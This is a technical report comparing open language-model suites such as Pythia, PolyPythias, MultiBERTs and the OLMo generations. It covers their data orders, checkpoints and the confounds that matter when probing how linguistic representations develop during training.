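# Open model suites with shared data order for probing how language models develop during training

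## Why comparing probes across unrelated models was unreliable

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, usually the next word or word fragment after a given passage. Its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, start out random, and training adjusts them over a very large body of text until the predictions become good. Most research on what a model has learned examines the finished weights. A smaller body of research examines copies saved during training and tries to find when a model comes to represent some property of language, such as the difference between a noun and a verb. Researchers without such copies had to compare finished models from different laboratories, and they could rarely tell from those comparisons what size or training had contributed.

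### Tokens, activations, checkpoints and probes

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Tokenizers differ in where they cut. One may keep "dogs" whole while another splits it into "dog" and "s", an example from Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues' *TokSuite* (2025). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from other tokens, a second component transforms each token's vector separately, and the layer adds both results to the vector it received. The vectors at a given layer are its activations. They depend on context, so "run" has one vector in "they run" and another in "a long run".

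At each training step, the model processes one batch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. A learning-rate schedule sets the size of these adjustments over the course of training, and the data order is the sequence in which the model sees the examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights from one step. The starting weights and the shuffling of the data are random, but a number called the seed determines both, so training again with a new seed produces a different model from the same recipe. A suite is a set of models that developers train by one documented recipe and release together for comparison.

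A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activations while the model's own weights stay frozen. The simplest kind is linear. For an activation vector h it computes

softmax(Wh + b),

where W has one row for each possible label, b is a list of offsets, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Fitting the probe means finding the W and b that best predict labels supplied by people. Since a linear probe can only weight and add the numbers it receives, a high score on new sentences indicates that the information is present in an accessible form. Whether the model makes any use of it is another matter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that later layers may never draw on what the probe finds, and that the probe may have latched on to a mere correlate, such as how common a word is.

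A researcher can probe for part of speech by running a few thousand tagged sentences through an early checkpoint, say from step 1,000, storing the activations and fitting a linear probe to predict tags such as noun, verb and adjective. The researcher then repeats the procedure on the last checkpoint of the same run and compares the two scores on sentences neither probe has seen. The tokenizer, architecture and tagged sentences are the same both times, so a higher score on the last checkpoint means that training between those two steps made part of speech easier to read from the activations. Developmental probing extends this to many checkpoints.

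Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, probed BERT, a model that fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text, over two million training steps and five seeds. They scored the probes by F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong tags and missed ones. Part-of-speech F1 rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, reaching 90% of its final value with 99.5% of training still to come. But the probe already scored above 60% at step 0, when the weights were random, probably because each word has a random but constant vector and the probe can memorize which words are usually nouns. Untrained models can score much higher on other tasks. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives a probe accuracy of 0.928 for an untrained model with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on a task that involves picking out who receives something in a sentence. A single score from one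 finished model is therefore weak evidence of what training contributed, and careful studies compare it with an untrained baseline.

People use only the last checkpoint of a model, and the argument for studying earlier ones relies on an analogy with evolution. Naomi Saphra, who studies language model training, argued in *Interpretability Creationism* that a structure in a finished model may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. In an interview in Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra gave the example of image classifiers with neurons that respond strongly to one class, such as cats. These neurons look indispensable, yet networks performed better when researchers stopped them from forming. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, treats a finished model as a snapshot of a process. It calls for a theory good enough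 to predict how a training run will turn out, to correct it midway and eventually to design it. Saphra and these colleagues are advocates for this approach, and some of them build the suites this report covers. Still, Saphra's practical advice, to repeat any analysis on several checkpoints, is easy to follow. Saphra also concedes that establishing causes requires intervening in a run as well as observing it.

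### One gap, many explanations

Suppose now that the two sets of activations come from models that two laboratories built separately, and that the larger model gives the better part-of-speech score. Size may be the reason, but the larger model was probably also trained on more text, from other sources and in another order, with a different tokenizer and learning-rate schedule, and its layers may differ in design. The scores alone are not enough to determine which of these seven differences explain the result.

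An early, careful comparison shows how hard it is to rule out explanations for differences in probe scores. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) ran the same probes on four models. Part-of-speech F1 was 94.0 for CoVe, a translation network, 95.0 for GPT, which predicts the next token, and 96.7 for both ELMo, an older kind of language model, and the smaller version of BERT. Tenney and colleagues stressed that the models differ in architecture, training task, and the amount and genre of text. GPT had learned from books and ELMo mostly from news, so they trained a new copy of GPT on ELMo's text. Across all the probing tasks, the new copy gained only 0.15 points on average and still trailed ELMo by nearly a point, so genre accounted for little of the difference. Testing that one explanation took a complete training run, and the remaining explanations were no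 easier to tell apart.

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used linear probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of events from the activations of two model families, Meta's Llama-2 and Pythia, a suite from the research group EleutherAI. Larger models did better. Gurnee and Tegmark also found an "especially striking" gap between the families, which they suspected was due to the amount of training text, since Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. They may well be right, but their design could not test this, because Llama-2 also has its own tokenizer, text and training settings, and Meta had released no Llama-2 checkpoint from the 300-billion-token mark to compare with Pythia.

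A probe's score can also fall with more training. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that probes for a word's lemma, its dictionary form, become less accurate over the training of both Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. In Pythia, accuracy on inflection, such as singular versus plural, stays high throughout. If two unrelated models differ on the lemma probe, the one with the lower score could be the one with more training.

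The tokenizer alone can change results. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with the same architecture, data sources and number of training tokens, gave shared tokens the same starting vectors, and varied only the tokenizer. Benchmark scores still differed noticeably. The same number of tokens can also represent different amounts of text. In this case, 100 billion tokens came to about 100 gigabytes with a byte-level tokenizer and about 471 with Google's Gemma-2 tokenizer. Tokenizer differences also complicate probing, because "dogs" yields one vector in one model and two in another, and the researcher has to choose which of the two to probe.

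The problem persists with newer models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models with roughly one billion parameters, using only prompts in which every word is a single token for all three. This makes the test sentences comparable, but the models still differ in training data and architecture. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) covers nineteen models and acknowledges that model family and tokenizer vary together, and that its design does not isolate the effects of architecture or training schedule.

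### The 2023 audit of model families

Models in a family from one developer should share much of their recipe across sizes, but no existing family met all the requirements that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) set in *Pythia*. They checked six families before building their own, looking for public models and data, consistent design across sizes, a documented training order common to every size, and checkpoints that a researcher could link to the exact text processed so far. The checkpoint counts below are for the model in each family with the fewest checkpoints.

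| Family | Public checkpoints | Obstacle to a controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 | Finished models only |
| GPT-3 | 1 | Access only through a paid interface; sizes are outside estimates |
| GPT-Neo | 30 | Architecture, code, tokenizer and data order differ between models |
| OPT | 2 | Training data not public |
| T5 | 1 | Finished models only; others later rebuilt the data from released code |
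| BLOOM | 8 | Small, undocumented differences in data between sizes |

With 30 checkpoints, GPT-Neo looks like the best of these, and researchers commonly used it as a suite. Biderman and colleagues judged that strictly speaking it was not one, although it came from EleutherAI, their own group. Differences among the models support that judgment. According to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of architectures, the smaller models restrict attention in every other layer to a window of 256 tokens, while the six-billion-parameter GPT-J came out of a separate code base and uses GPT-2's tokenizer. The largest member, GPT-NeoX-20B, has a new tokenizer. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes it as equal to GPT-2's in vocabulary size but fitted to the Pile, the models' training corpus, with added tokens for runs of spaces. The effect on code is large, with a sample of web-page markup in *GPT-NeoX-20B*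 (2022) taking 430 tokens with the old tokenizer and 257 with the new. A plot of probe scores against size for this family therefore changes tokenizers at the last point, and a jump there could come from the new tokenizer as well as the larger size.

BLOOM came closer to a shared data order, since its developers trained the models mostly in one known order. But when a run became unstable, they rewound it and skipped the problem sequences, so the different model sizes did not process exactly the same text, and the differences are undocumented. Such small differences probably hardly matter for a part-of-speech probe, but they matter a good deal to anyone checking whether a model had already seen a particular passage at a given step.

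A shortage of checkpoints is the more serious obstacle to dating when a model learns something, and OPT had both few checkpoints and private training data. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the earliest trained BERT checkpoint available to them, from step 20,000, already held nearly as much information for many tasks as the final one, so they had to train their own models to cover the earlier steps. In the larger released models they tried, performance had also converged by the first available checkpoint, and the releases did not include counts of the tokens each checkpoint had processed. GPT-2 and OPT also lack an initial checkpoint, so *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) uses newly randomized networks as untrained controls for them, whereas for Pythia it uses the released initial checkpoints.

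### The comparisons a controlled suite permits

A controlled suite holds fixed most of the factors that could explain a difference in probe scores, which lets researchers follow one run over time. Checkpoints from that run share a tokenizer, architecture and starting weights, so a change in score between them comes from the text processed in between and the learning-rate schedule.

A shared data order also lets researchers compare models of several sizes at the same point in training. At step 10,000, Pythia models of different sizes trained on the same version of the corpus have processed the same tokens in the same order. They differ only in size and the few settings that developers tie to it, such as the learning rate. *Shades of Zero* (2025), a study of whether models distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones, illustrates the difficulty of comparing sizes without such a suite.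 To study training time, it uses ten checkpoints of a single OLMo-7B run, from 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. To study size, it combines three GPT-2 models and two Llama-3 models, from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. A trend across the OLMo checkpoints reflects training, but a trend across the other five models may reflect size or anything else that changed between GPT-2 in 2019 and Llama-3 in 2024.

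Training several models of the same size with different seeds shows how much results vary by chance. Without that measurement, researchers can't tell whether a two-point gap between sizes is larger than the gap that retraining either model would produce. Biderman and colleagues trained only one model per size and data version because of the cost, which they estimated at roughly $10 million for 25 seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later added nine runs for each of five small sizes, varying the starting weights and the composition of the batches.

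With these runs, van der Wal and colleagues could make all three comparisons at once. Across seeds and model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, probe scores for part of speech and other linguistic properties began to improve around step 1,000 and rose rapidly until about step 10,000, with higher scores in the larger models. The step numbers match those from BERT, but 10,000 steps meant about 133 million tokens in the BERT runs and about 21 billion in Pythia's, more than 150 times as many. BERT and Pythia also differ in training task, text and tokenizer, so the match is not enough to establish a general law or to determine whether the timing depends on steps or tokens.

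## Choosing a suite by what it holds fixed

No public suite holds everything fixed, mostly because training runs are expensive, so the choice of suite depends on the comparison a study needs to make. Pythia gives eight model sizes the same text in the same order, but has only one run of each. MultiBERTs has 25 runs of a single size and reshuffles the text for every run. The OLMo models are stronger and were trained on far more text, but it is hard to tell whether the different sizes in later generations share a data order.

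The table covers pretraining, the long main stage of training. "Rebuilt" in the last column means a researcher can recover the exact text of each batch.

| Suite | Sizes (parameters) | Runs per size | Tokenizer | Data | Do sizes share a data order? | Checkpoints | Can batches be rebuilt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 1 per data version | GPT-NeoX-20B | The Pile, standard or deduplicated | Yes, within a data version (2.8B needs checking) | 154: step 0, powers of two to 512, then every 1,000 to 143,000 | Yes, with a released script |
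| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10 | GPT-NeoX-20B | The Pile, standard | Apparently, within a seed | The same 154 for each run | Yes, with index files for each seed |
| MultiBERTs | One (BERT-Base) | 25 | BERT, uncased | BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia | Only one size; order differs between runs | Final model for all 25; 28 during training for five | No batch record listed in the release |
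| OLMo 1 | 1B, 7B | 1B: one; 7B: several | GPT-NeoX-20B, modified | Dolma | Stated, but token counts cast doubt on it | Hundreds | Yes, with order files |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 1 | Adapted from OpenAI's cl100k | OLMo 2 Mix 1124 | Same mix; shared order not established | At least every 1,000 steps | Yes, though outside researchers had developers' help |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | 1 | Same as OLMo 2 | Dolma 3 Mix | Not established | All intermediate checkpoints | Not established |

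### What a new seed changes

Training programs usually join documents end to end, with a marker after each, and cut the result into sequences of equal length. A batch is a group of these sequences, 1,024 in Pythia. The program can shuffle the documents before cutting, the sequences after cutting, or both, and this choice determines what a new seed changes.

*Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes how the training data was prepared for OLMo 1, the first generation of models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). The documents were joined and cut into chunks of 2,048 tokens, and the chunks were then shuffled. A different shuffle would keep the same chunks and change only their order and their grouping into batches.

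GPT-NeoX, the program that trained Pythia and PolyPythias, shuffles documents before joining them. Suppose documents A, B and C have three, four and five tokens, and each sequence is four tokens long. If one seed puts the documents in the order A, B, C, the sequences are a1 a2 a3 b1, b2 b3 b4 c1, and c2 c3 c4 c5. If another seed puts them in the order B, C, A, the sequences are b1 b2 b3 b4, c1 c2 c3 c4, and c5 a1 a2 a3. The two seeds use the same twelve tokens but have no sequence in common. For this reason, van der Wal and colleagues say that their seeds vary "batch composition" rather than "data order".

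A researcher who wants to know when two PolyPythias seeds saw the same text therefore has to search for a passage or document rather than a sequence, because the sequences differ between seeds. A passage that is whole in one run may be split across two sequences in the next. The documents around it also change. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading*, the guide to AI2's newer training program, notes that when documents are simply joined and cut into sequences, a model attends to tokens from several documents at once, so a document's neighbours form part of its context. These differences probably matter little for a part-of-speech probe, but they matter much more in a study of what the model learned from one document.

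Besides joining documents and cutting them into sequences, OLMo-core can fit whole documents into sequences with as little padding as possible, splitting only those longer than a sequence, or interleave pieces of different documents. It can also join and cut documents but block attention between them. The same corpus and seed can therefore give different sequences under different settings, so anyone rebuilding a run needs its loader settings as well as its seed.

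### Pythia

Biderman and colleagues trained each of Pythia's eight sizes twice, once on the standard Pile and once on a deduplicated copy with near-identical documents removed. Every run processed 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step (2,097,152 tokens) for 143,000 steps, or just under 300 billion tokens in total.

This total falls between the sizes of the two corpora. The standard Pile comes to 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokenizer, so the standard models may not have trained on all of it, and Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to count from the actual batches instead of from the corpus. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so those models went through it about one and a half times. *CheckMIABench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect whether a model trained on a given text, places the end of the first pass, or epoch, at about step 98,500. After that, the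 deduplicated models repeat the same text in a new order, so a rise in a probe's score does not come from new text.

The two versions of one size, such as Pythia-1B and Pythia-1B-deduped, train on different batches, so they are not an order-matched pair even though they have processed the same number of tokens at any given step. Comparing them can show whether deduplication makes a difference overall, but not what a particular batch did. With one run of each version, the comparison also mixes chance differences between runs with the effect of the data.

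Pythia's checkpoints are densest at the start of training. Biderman and colleagues saved eleven before step 1,000, at step 0 and at each power of two from 1 to 512. From step 1,000 on, they saved one every 1,000 steps, for another 143.

The 2.8-billion-parameter models need care because the one released as pythia-2.8b-deduped was very probably trained on the standard Pile. The evidence comes from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which develops a way to prove that one model derives from another. The method relies on the fact that language models remember recent training text slightly better than older text. It correlates the probability a model gives to many training sequences with the position of those sequences in the recorded order. If the model was trained in that order, later sequences should be slightly more probable.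 Otherwise, the correlation should be close to zero. When Kuditipudi and colleagues applied this method to pythia-2.8b-deduped, the results pointed to the standard Pile, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a write-up on a personal website, reaches the same conclusion by a different method. It describes restarting training from the released step-0 checkpoint on each version of the Pile and measuring how far the resulting weights were from the published ones. In the closest reproduction, the distance was 2.36 for the standard Pile and 2.63 for the deduplicated one. The gap is small, but the standard Pile gave closer weights in every 2.8B configuration that tried both versions. In a control run with pythia-70m-deduped, whose training data is not in doubt, the deduplicated Pile gave closer weights, as expected. The write-up calls the evidence "convincing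 but not conclusive". Together with the correlation test, this evidence is reason enough not to treat the model as deduplicated.

The same author found corrupt files for the standard 2.8B model. In one file format, every checkpoint held the same weights, nearly identical to those of the finished deduplicated model. Someone who probed these checkpoints would see no change over training and might conclude that the model already encoded parts of speech at step 0. In another format, each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated model's checkpoint from the same step, so a comparison of the two models would show that deduplication has no effect. EleutherAI was repairing the files when the write-up appeared, but researchers may still have old copies. Comparing the weights of a few checkpoints with each other, and with those of the other data version, takes minutes and would catch both faults.

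### PolyPythias and MultiBERTs

PolyPythias has 50 runs, including the existing Pythia runs, and about 7,000 of its checkpoints are new. The new runs use the standard Pile and Pythia's schedule of 154 checkpoints. Each numbered seed changes both the starting weights and the batch composition, so a difference between seeds 1 and 2 could come from either.

Researchers can separate the effects of the data seed and the starting weights at only one size, 160 million parameters. A collection by van der Wal and colleagues on Hugging Face, the website that hosts the models, includes six further runs at that size. Three differ from the original model only in their data seed, and three only in their starting weights. Comparing them gives a rough idea, but not a precise estimate, of which source of chance matters more for a given probe.

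The same collection lists the original 14M and 31M models (seed 0) under names that end in "-deduped", whereas the paper describes the new runs as using the standard Pile. If the names are right, seed 0 was trained on different text than seeds 1 to 9, and a study that pools all ten would include the effect of that difference in its estimate of how much results vary by chance. Leaving out seed 0 at these two sizes avoids this and leaves nine runs at each size.

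MultiBERTs has more runs, but all of one size, so it cannot support comparisons across sizes. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-Base 25 times on BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia, for two million steps of 256 sequences each, to test whether published results about BERT hold for its training procedure or only for the one released copy. They therefore deliberately varied both the starting weights and the shuffling of the data between runs. As a result, researchers cannot match two runs batch by batch or separate the effect of the weights from that of the shuffling.

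It is also a poor choice for studying early learning. Five of the 25 runs have 28 checkpoints each, every 20,000 steps up to 200,000 and every 100,000 after that. The first checkpoint comes after about 2.6 billion tokens, too late to catch the early rise in BERT's part-of-speech scores. The suite is better suited to questions about finished models, where its 25 runs give a much better estimate of chance variation than PolyPythias' ten.

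An older set of GPT-2 models lies between the two. Van der Wal and colleagues describe ten runs at two sizes, 124 and 355 million parameters, with 600 checkpoints per run. That is nearly four times as many as Pythia has, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### The three OLMo generations

Groeneveld and colleagues state that every OLMo 1 run shuffled its sequences in exactly the same way and that the released files are enough to reconstruct each batch. They trained the 7B model once on AMD processors on the LUMI supercomputer and once on NVIDIA processors at MosaicML. It is rare to have two large models trained in the same data order on different machines, and probing both would give some idea of how much hardware and small differences in batch size matter.

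The 1B and 7B OLMo models may not share a data order. Groeneveld and colleagues describe a training set of two trillion tokens, and *CheckMIABench* reports that the 7B model finished its first pass at step 452,000 of 556,000 and then started on a reshuffled copy. AI2's documentation of its training code accordingly lists two order files for the 7B model, one for each epoch. For the 1B model, it lists three trillion training tokens but only one order file, for epoch 1. Three trillion tokens would take more than one pass over a two-trillion-token set, so the released 1B model was most likely trained on a larger sample of Dolma, in which case the two models have different orders. The order and configuration files for both models are public, so a researcher can check whether the first few batches match before designing a study that depends on a shared order.

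Two OLMo 1 runs can follow the same data order and still be at different places in it at step 100,000, because their batch sizes can differ. Groeneveld and colleagues give the batch size as approximately four million tokens, with minor differences between the two clusters. Dividing the 7B model's 2.46 trillion tokens by its 556,000 steps gives about 4.42 million tokens per step, about 5% more than the nominal 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Matching checkpoints by position in the data order is therefore safer than matching them by step number.

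The four OLMo 2 sizes share a corpus. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a mix of 3.9 trillion tokens, more than 95% of it from the web. According to AI2's *OLMo 2 32B*, the 7B model made one pass through it, the 13B model 1.3 passes and the 32B model 1.5. Walsh and colleagues do not mention a common order in their account of the recipe and the pretraining data, and AI2 trained the 32B model with a newer program than the smaller sizes. Larger OLMo 2 models also use larger batches, so even a common order would not give them the same batch at the same step. Until someone compares the orders directly, a difference between OLMo 2 sizes could reflect the data each had been trained on by that point in training as well as its size.

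Unlike Pythia, OLMo 2 has a mid-training stage, a shorter stage after pretraining in which the model trains on selected high-quality text while the learning rate falls to zero. Walsh and colleagues ran this stage three times for the 7B model, on 50 billion tokens each time and in different random orders, and averaged the three sets of weights to make the final model. For the 13B and 32B models, they averaged three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. Because the averaged model isn't a checkpoint from any single training run, a developmental curve should end with the last checkpoint of one mid-training run. The averaged model, if included, should be plotted separately.

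OLMo 3 has two sizes, 7B and 32B. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained the 7B model for one pass over a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens and stopped the 32B model at 5.5 trillion. AI2's descriptions of the data are hard to reconcile. *Dolma 3 Pool* points to a single six-trillion-token mix for both models, but *Dolma 3 Mix (5.5T)* presents a collection of about 5.5 trillion tokens as the data for the 32B model. The smaller collection may be the part of the larger mix that the 32B model reached before it stopped, or it may be a separate selection, in which case the two sizes would also differ in their text. Neither description establishes a shared order, so comparisons between the two sizes should treat order as uncontrolled.

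The stages of OLMo 3 are at least easy to tell apart. AI2 labels the 32B model's pretraining checkpoints "stage1", its mid-training checkpoints "stage2" and those from a final stage of training on long documents "stage3", each with a step number. Mid-training labels also include an "ingredient" number, because Ettinger and colleagues ran that stage twice in parallel for the 32B model and merged the results. As with OLMo 2, a curve from stage 1 to stage 3 therefore includes a point where separate runs were merged.

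The spacing of OLMo checkpoints limits their use for studying early learning. AI2 provides OLMo 2 checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps, which is every 8.4 billion tokens for the 13B and 32B models. If the OLMo models learn parts of speech after about as many tokens as Pythia did, only two checkpoints at that spacing would fall within the steep early rise in probe scores. The OLMo checkpoints are much better for following slow changes late in training, over trillions of tokens that Pythia never reached.

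### Rebuilding the batches

A recorded data order is useful only if researchers can turn it back into text. For every suite, the basic procedure is to download the tokenized corpus, already cut or ready to cut into sequences, and a list that gives their order. If each batch has B sequences and batches count from 0, batch k consists of entries kB to (k + 1)B − 1 in the list. The checkpoint at step t has learned from batches 0 to t − 1. An off-by-one error is easy to make here, and it would matter among Pythia's earliest checkpoints, which are a single step apart.

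Biderman and colleagues provide Pythia's tokenized files and a script that reproduces the data loader, so researchers can save any batch to disk. The original files are in a format made for the training program, but pietrolesci has republished the deduplicated training data on Hugging Face, in its shuffled form, as Parquet files, which ordinary data-analysis software can open.

PolyPythias uses a separate data order for each seed. EleutherAI's *pile preshuffled seeds* contains ten folders, seed 0 to seed 9. Each folder has three index files, which map the documents, map the sequences cut from them, and record the shuffled order of those sequences. Each set of files covers 147,164,160 sequences, half a percent more than the 146,432,000 a run uses. There are no separate sets for each model size, which implies that all five sizes trained on the same batches for a given seed.

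EleutherAI tells users to combine these files with the "preshuffled" Pile, but *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* reports that this version is one continuous stream without document boundaries and that shuffling documents has no effect on it. Decoding a few batches under two seeds would show whether the text is sensible and the sequences differ.

OLMo 1's order files work as described above, and AI2 supplies about twenty lines of code that print the tokens of any batch. The code correctly reads B from the run's configuration file, since B is not always 2,048. AI2 also stores the state of the optimizer (the part of the training program that computes weight updates) with each checkpoint, so researchers can resume a run from the middle and change what comes next.

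Rebuilding OLMo 2's data order takes more work, but outside researchers have managed it. Kuditipudi and colleagues used the ordered pretraining data of five model families: the two versions of Pythia, OLMo 1, the intermediate release OLMo-1.7, and OLMo 2. They thank two people, one of them a lead developer of OLMo 2, for help reconstructing the OLMo data. Their correlation test also checks whether the reconstructed order is right. In each family, they took up to a million short sequences from the first epoch and tested a model of about seven billion parameters at the end of that epoch. The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but with enough sequences they were clear in all five families. A wrong order would have produced no correlation. Anyone unsure of a rebuilt order can run the same test, given enough computing time to score the sequences.

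Knowing the batches doesn't guarantee that a run can be repeated exactly. The Pythia write-up reports restarting the 70M model from its own step-0 checkpoint, with the right data and the original software versions, but the weights still drifted from the published ones. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.9999 at step 128 and 0.93 at step 1,000. Small rounding differences from using fewer processors are a likely cause, since in the 2.8B tests the setups closest to the original came closest to the published weights. A study that retrains part of a run with altered text should therefore also retrain it with the unaltered text on the same machines, or show that the effect is much larger than this drift.

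### Newer and smaller additions

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues made particularly good use of a recorded order in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026), which repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B. AI2 had released three runs of this stage, with seeds 42, 666 and 42069. Banaei and colleagues rebuilt the order for seed 42, a series of 12,212,224 chunks of 4,096 tokens, and replaced 24,081 chunks with their own documents. Their model and AI2's processed identical text at every other position.

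Banaei and colleagues chose documents in 7,814 pairs, matched for source, length and difficulty, and picked at random which one of each pair to insert. Both runs have 24 checkpoints at matching steps. With such a pair of runs, a researcher can study how a handful of documents changed a model's activations, which can't be done directly with Pythia or PolyPythias. Banaei and colleagues have promised to release the checkpoints. But the design covers only one model size and one short stage at the end of training, when the model has already learned from four trillion tokens, so it can't be used to study when basic grammar appears.

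Pico, a 2025 suite of small models from about 11 to 570 million parameters trained on Dolma, comes with software that saves activations and gradients (the signals that drive weight updates) alongside the weights, which spares researchers some recomputation. Open-sci-ref 0.01, also from 2025, keeps the architecture the same and varies the corpus, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters trained on eight public datasets. It is suited to testing whether a result from the Pile also holds for other text, which is hard to do with Pythia because its two data versions are closely related.

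### Which suite fits which question

Pythia is the best choice for testing whether larger models learn something earlier, as long as all the models compared use the same data version. One advantage of the standard version is that training never starts a second pass over the corpus. Another is that PolyPythias uses it too, so three sizes (70M, 160M and 410M) have ten runs each, which show how much results vary by chance. The 2.8B model is the main problem in both versions, but leaving it out still gives seven sizes. A researcher who needs it could treat the 2.8B model labelled "deduped" as a standard one, since the evidence suggests it is, but should say so and also report the results without it.

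PolyPythias alone is enough to test whether a curve would look the same if the model were retrained, as long as models of up to 410 million parameters are large enough for the study. Only its six extra runs at 160 million parameters can show whether the variation comes from the starting weights or the training text. MultiBERTs suits claims about BERT, or claims about finished models that need many runs more than a range of sizes.

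The OLMo models are well suited to testing whether a finding from Pythia holds in stronger models trained on more than ten times as much text. It is best to follow one size at a time, and OLMo 2 7B is a good candidate because its pretraining order has already passed the correlation test and its three mid-training runs start from the same point with the order reshuffled. OLMo 2 7B and 32B share a tokenizer and a corpus, so comparing them is much better controlled than comparing models from different laboratories, but it can't show that size alone made the difference.

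The quality of the training data record matters more than model size for tracing a result back to particular text. Pythia and the 7B runs of OLMo 1 have public files for every batch, so a researcher can start with those without asking the developers for anything.

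## Checking what still differs between model sizes

Pythia's eight models differ in more than size. They share a tokenizer, context length, batch size, number of steps and basic layer design, but their learning rates differ by a factor of eight, the one-billion-parameter model has fewer layers than one less than half its size, and up to three models have a training setting that the others don't. Researchers often choose Pythia because they take its models to be identical apart from size. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) gives this as its reason, describing the models as "varying only in parameter count" and the architecture as free of confounds.

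The table uses the settings that Biderman and colleagues published and the exact parameter counts from *Pythia-70M*, EleutherAI's Hugging Face page for that model. Width is the length of the activation vectors. Non-embedding parameters are all of a model's weights except the two tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. The width per head and the last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

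| Size | Layers | Width | Heads | Width per head | Peak learning rate | Training tokens per non-embedding parameter | Parameters in the two token tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 10.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 15,900 | 73% |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,530 | 48% |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 992 | 25% |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 372 | 20% |
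| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 248 | 15% |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 119 | 9% |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 47 | 6% |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 26 | 4% |

For a model with L layers of width d, the number of non-embedding parameters is

L(12d² + 13d) + 2d,

which reproduces all eight published counts exactly. The 12d² covers the large matrices in each layer, and the smaller terms cover offsets and normalization. Depth and width therefore fix a model's size completely. The number of heads doesn't appear in the formula, so developers can change it without making the model any larger or smaller.

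### Learning rate

Every Pythia model's learning rate follows the same cosine curve from its peak down to a tenth of that peak, so the ratio between any two sizes' rates stays constant. The 70M model's rate is always 8.3 times the 12B model's. It stays above the 12B model's peak of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ until about step 129,000 of 143,000, and ends at 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

Pythia's optimizer, Adam, rescales each update so that its size depends mostly on the learning rate and only weakly on the size of the gradient. The small models use higher learning rates, so each step moves their weights further. Early in training, this may help them learn easy properties in fewer steps. Near the end, it may keep their weights moving more and slightly reduce their accuracy on a probe.

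If higher learning rates do speed up early learning, they give the smaller models an early advantage. A finding that the 12B model encodes part of speech earlier than the 70M model would then be stronger than it looks, because the larger model did so with a lower rate. A finding that two sizes learn something at the same step would be harder to interpret, because the larger model's lower rate could have cancelled out an advantage of size. The same difficulty applies to the PolyPythias result that probe scores begin to rise around step 1,000 at every size from 14M to 410M, since the peak rate falls from 1.0 × 10⁻³ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ across those sizes.

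Among the original sizes, the 410M and 1B models have the same learning rate, as do the 6.9B and 12B models. According to EleutherAI's project notes, copied at ecosyste.ms, the later 14M and 31M models have the same learning rate as the 70M model.

### Depth, width and attention heads

Depth rises with size except at 1B. The 1B model has 16 layers, compared with 24 in the 410M model, but is twice as wide. This matters when probing a fixed layer, because layer 12 is halfway through the 410M model, three quarters of the way through the 1B model and a third of the way through the 12B model.

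Comparing layers by their relative position helps, but the 1B model still has fewer layers in which to build up a result than the 410M and 1.4B models. Part of speech probably needs little processing, so a probe for it may not be affected. Working out which noun a pronoun refers to may take several layers, so the 1B model could score lower on that than its size suggests. A dip at 1B in a plot of score against size is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size. Some models of different sizes do have the same number of layers. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24, the 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32, and the three smallest models (14M, 31M and 70M) all have six.

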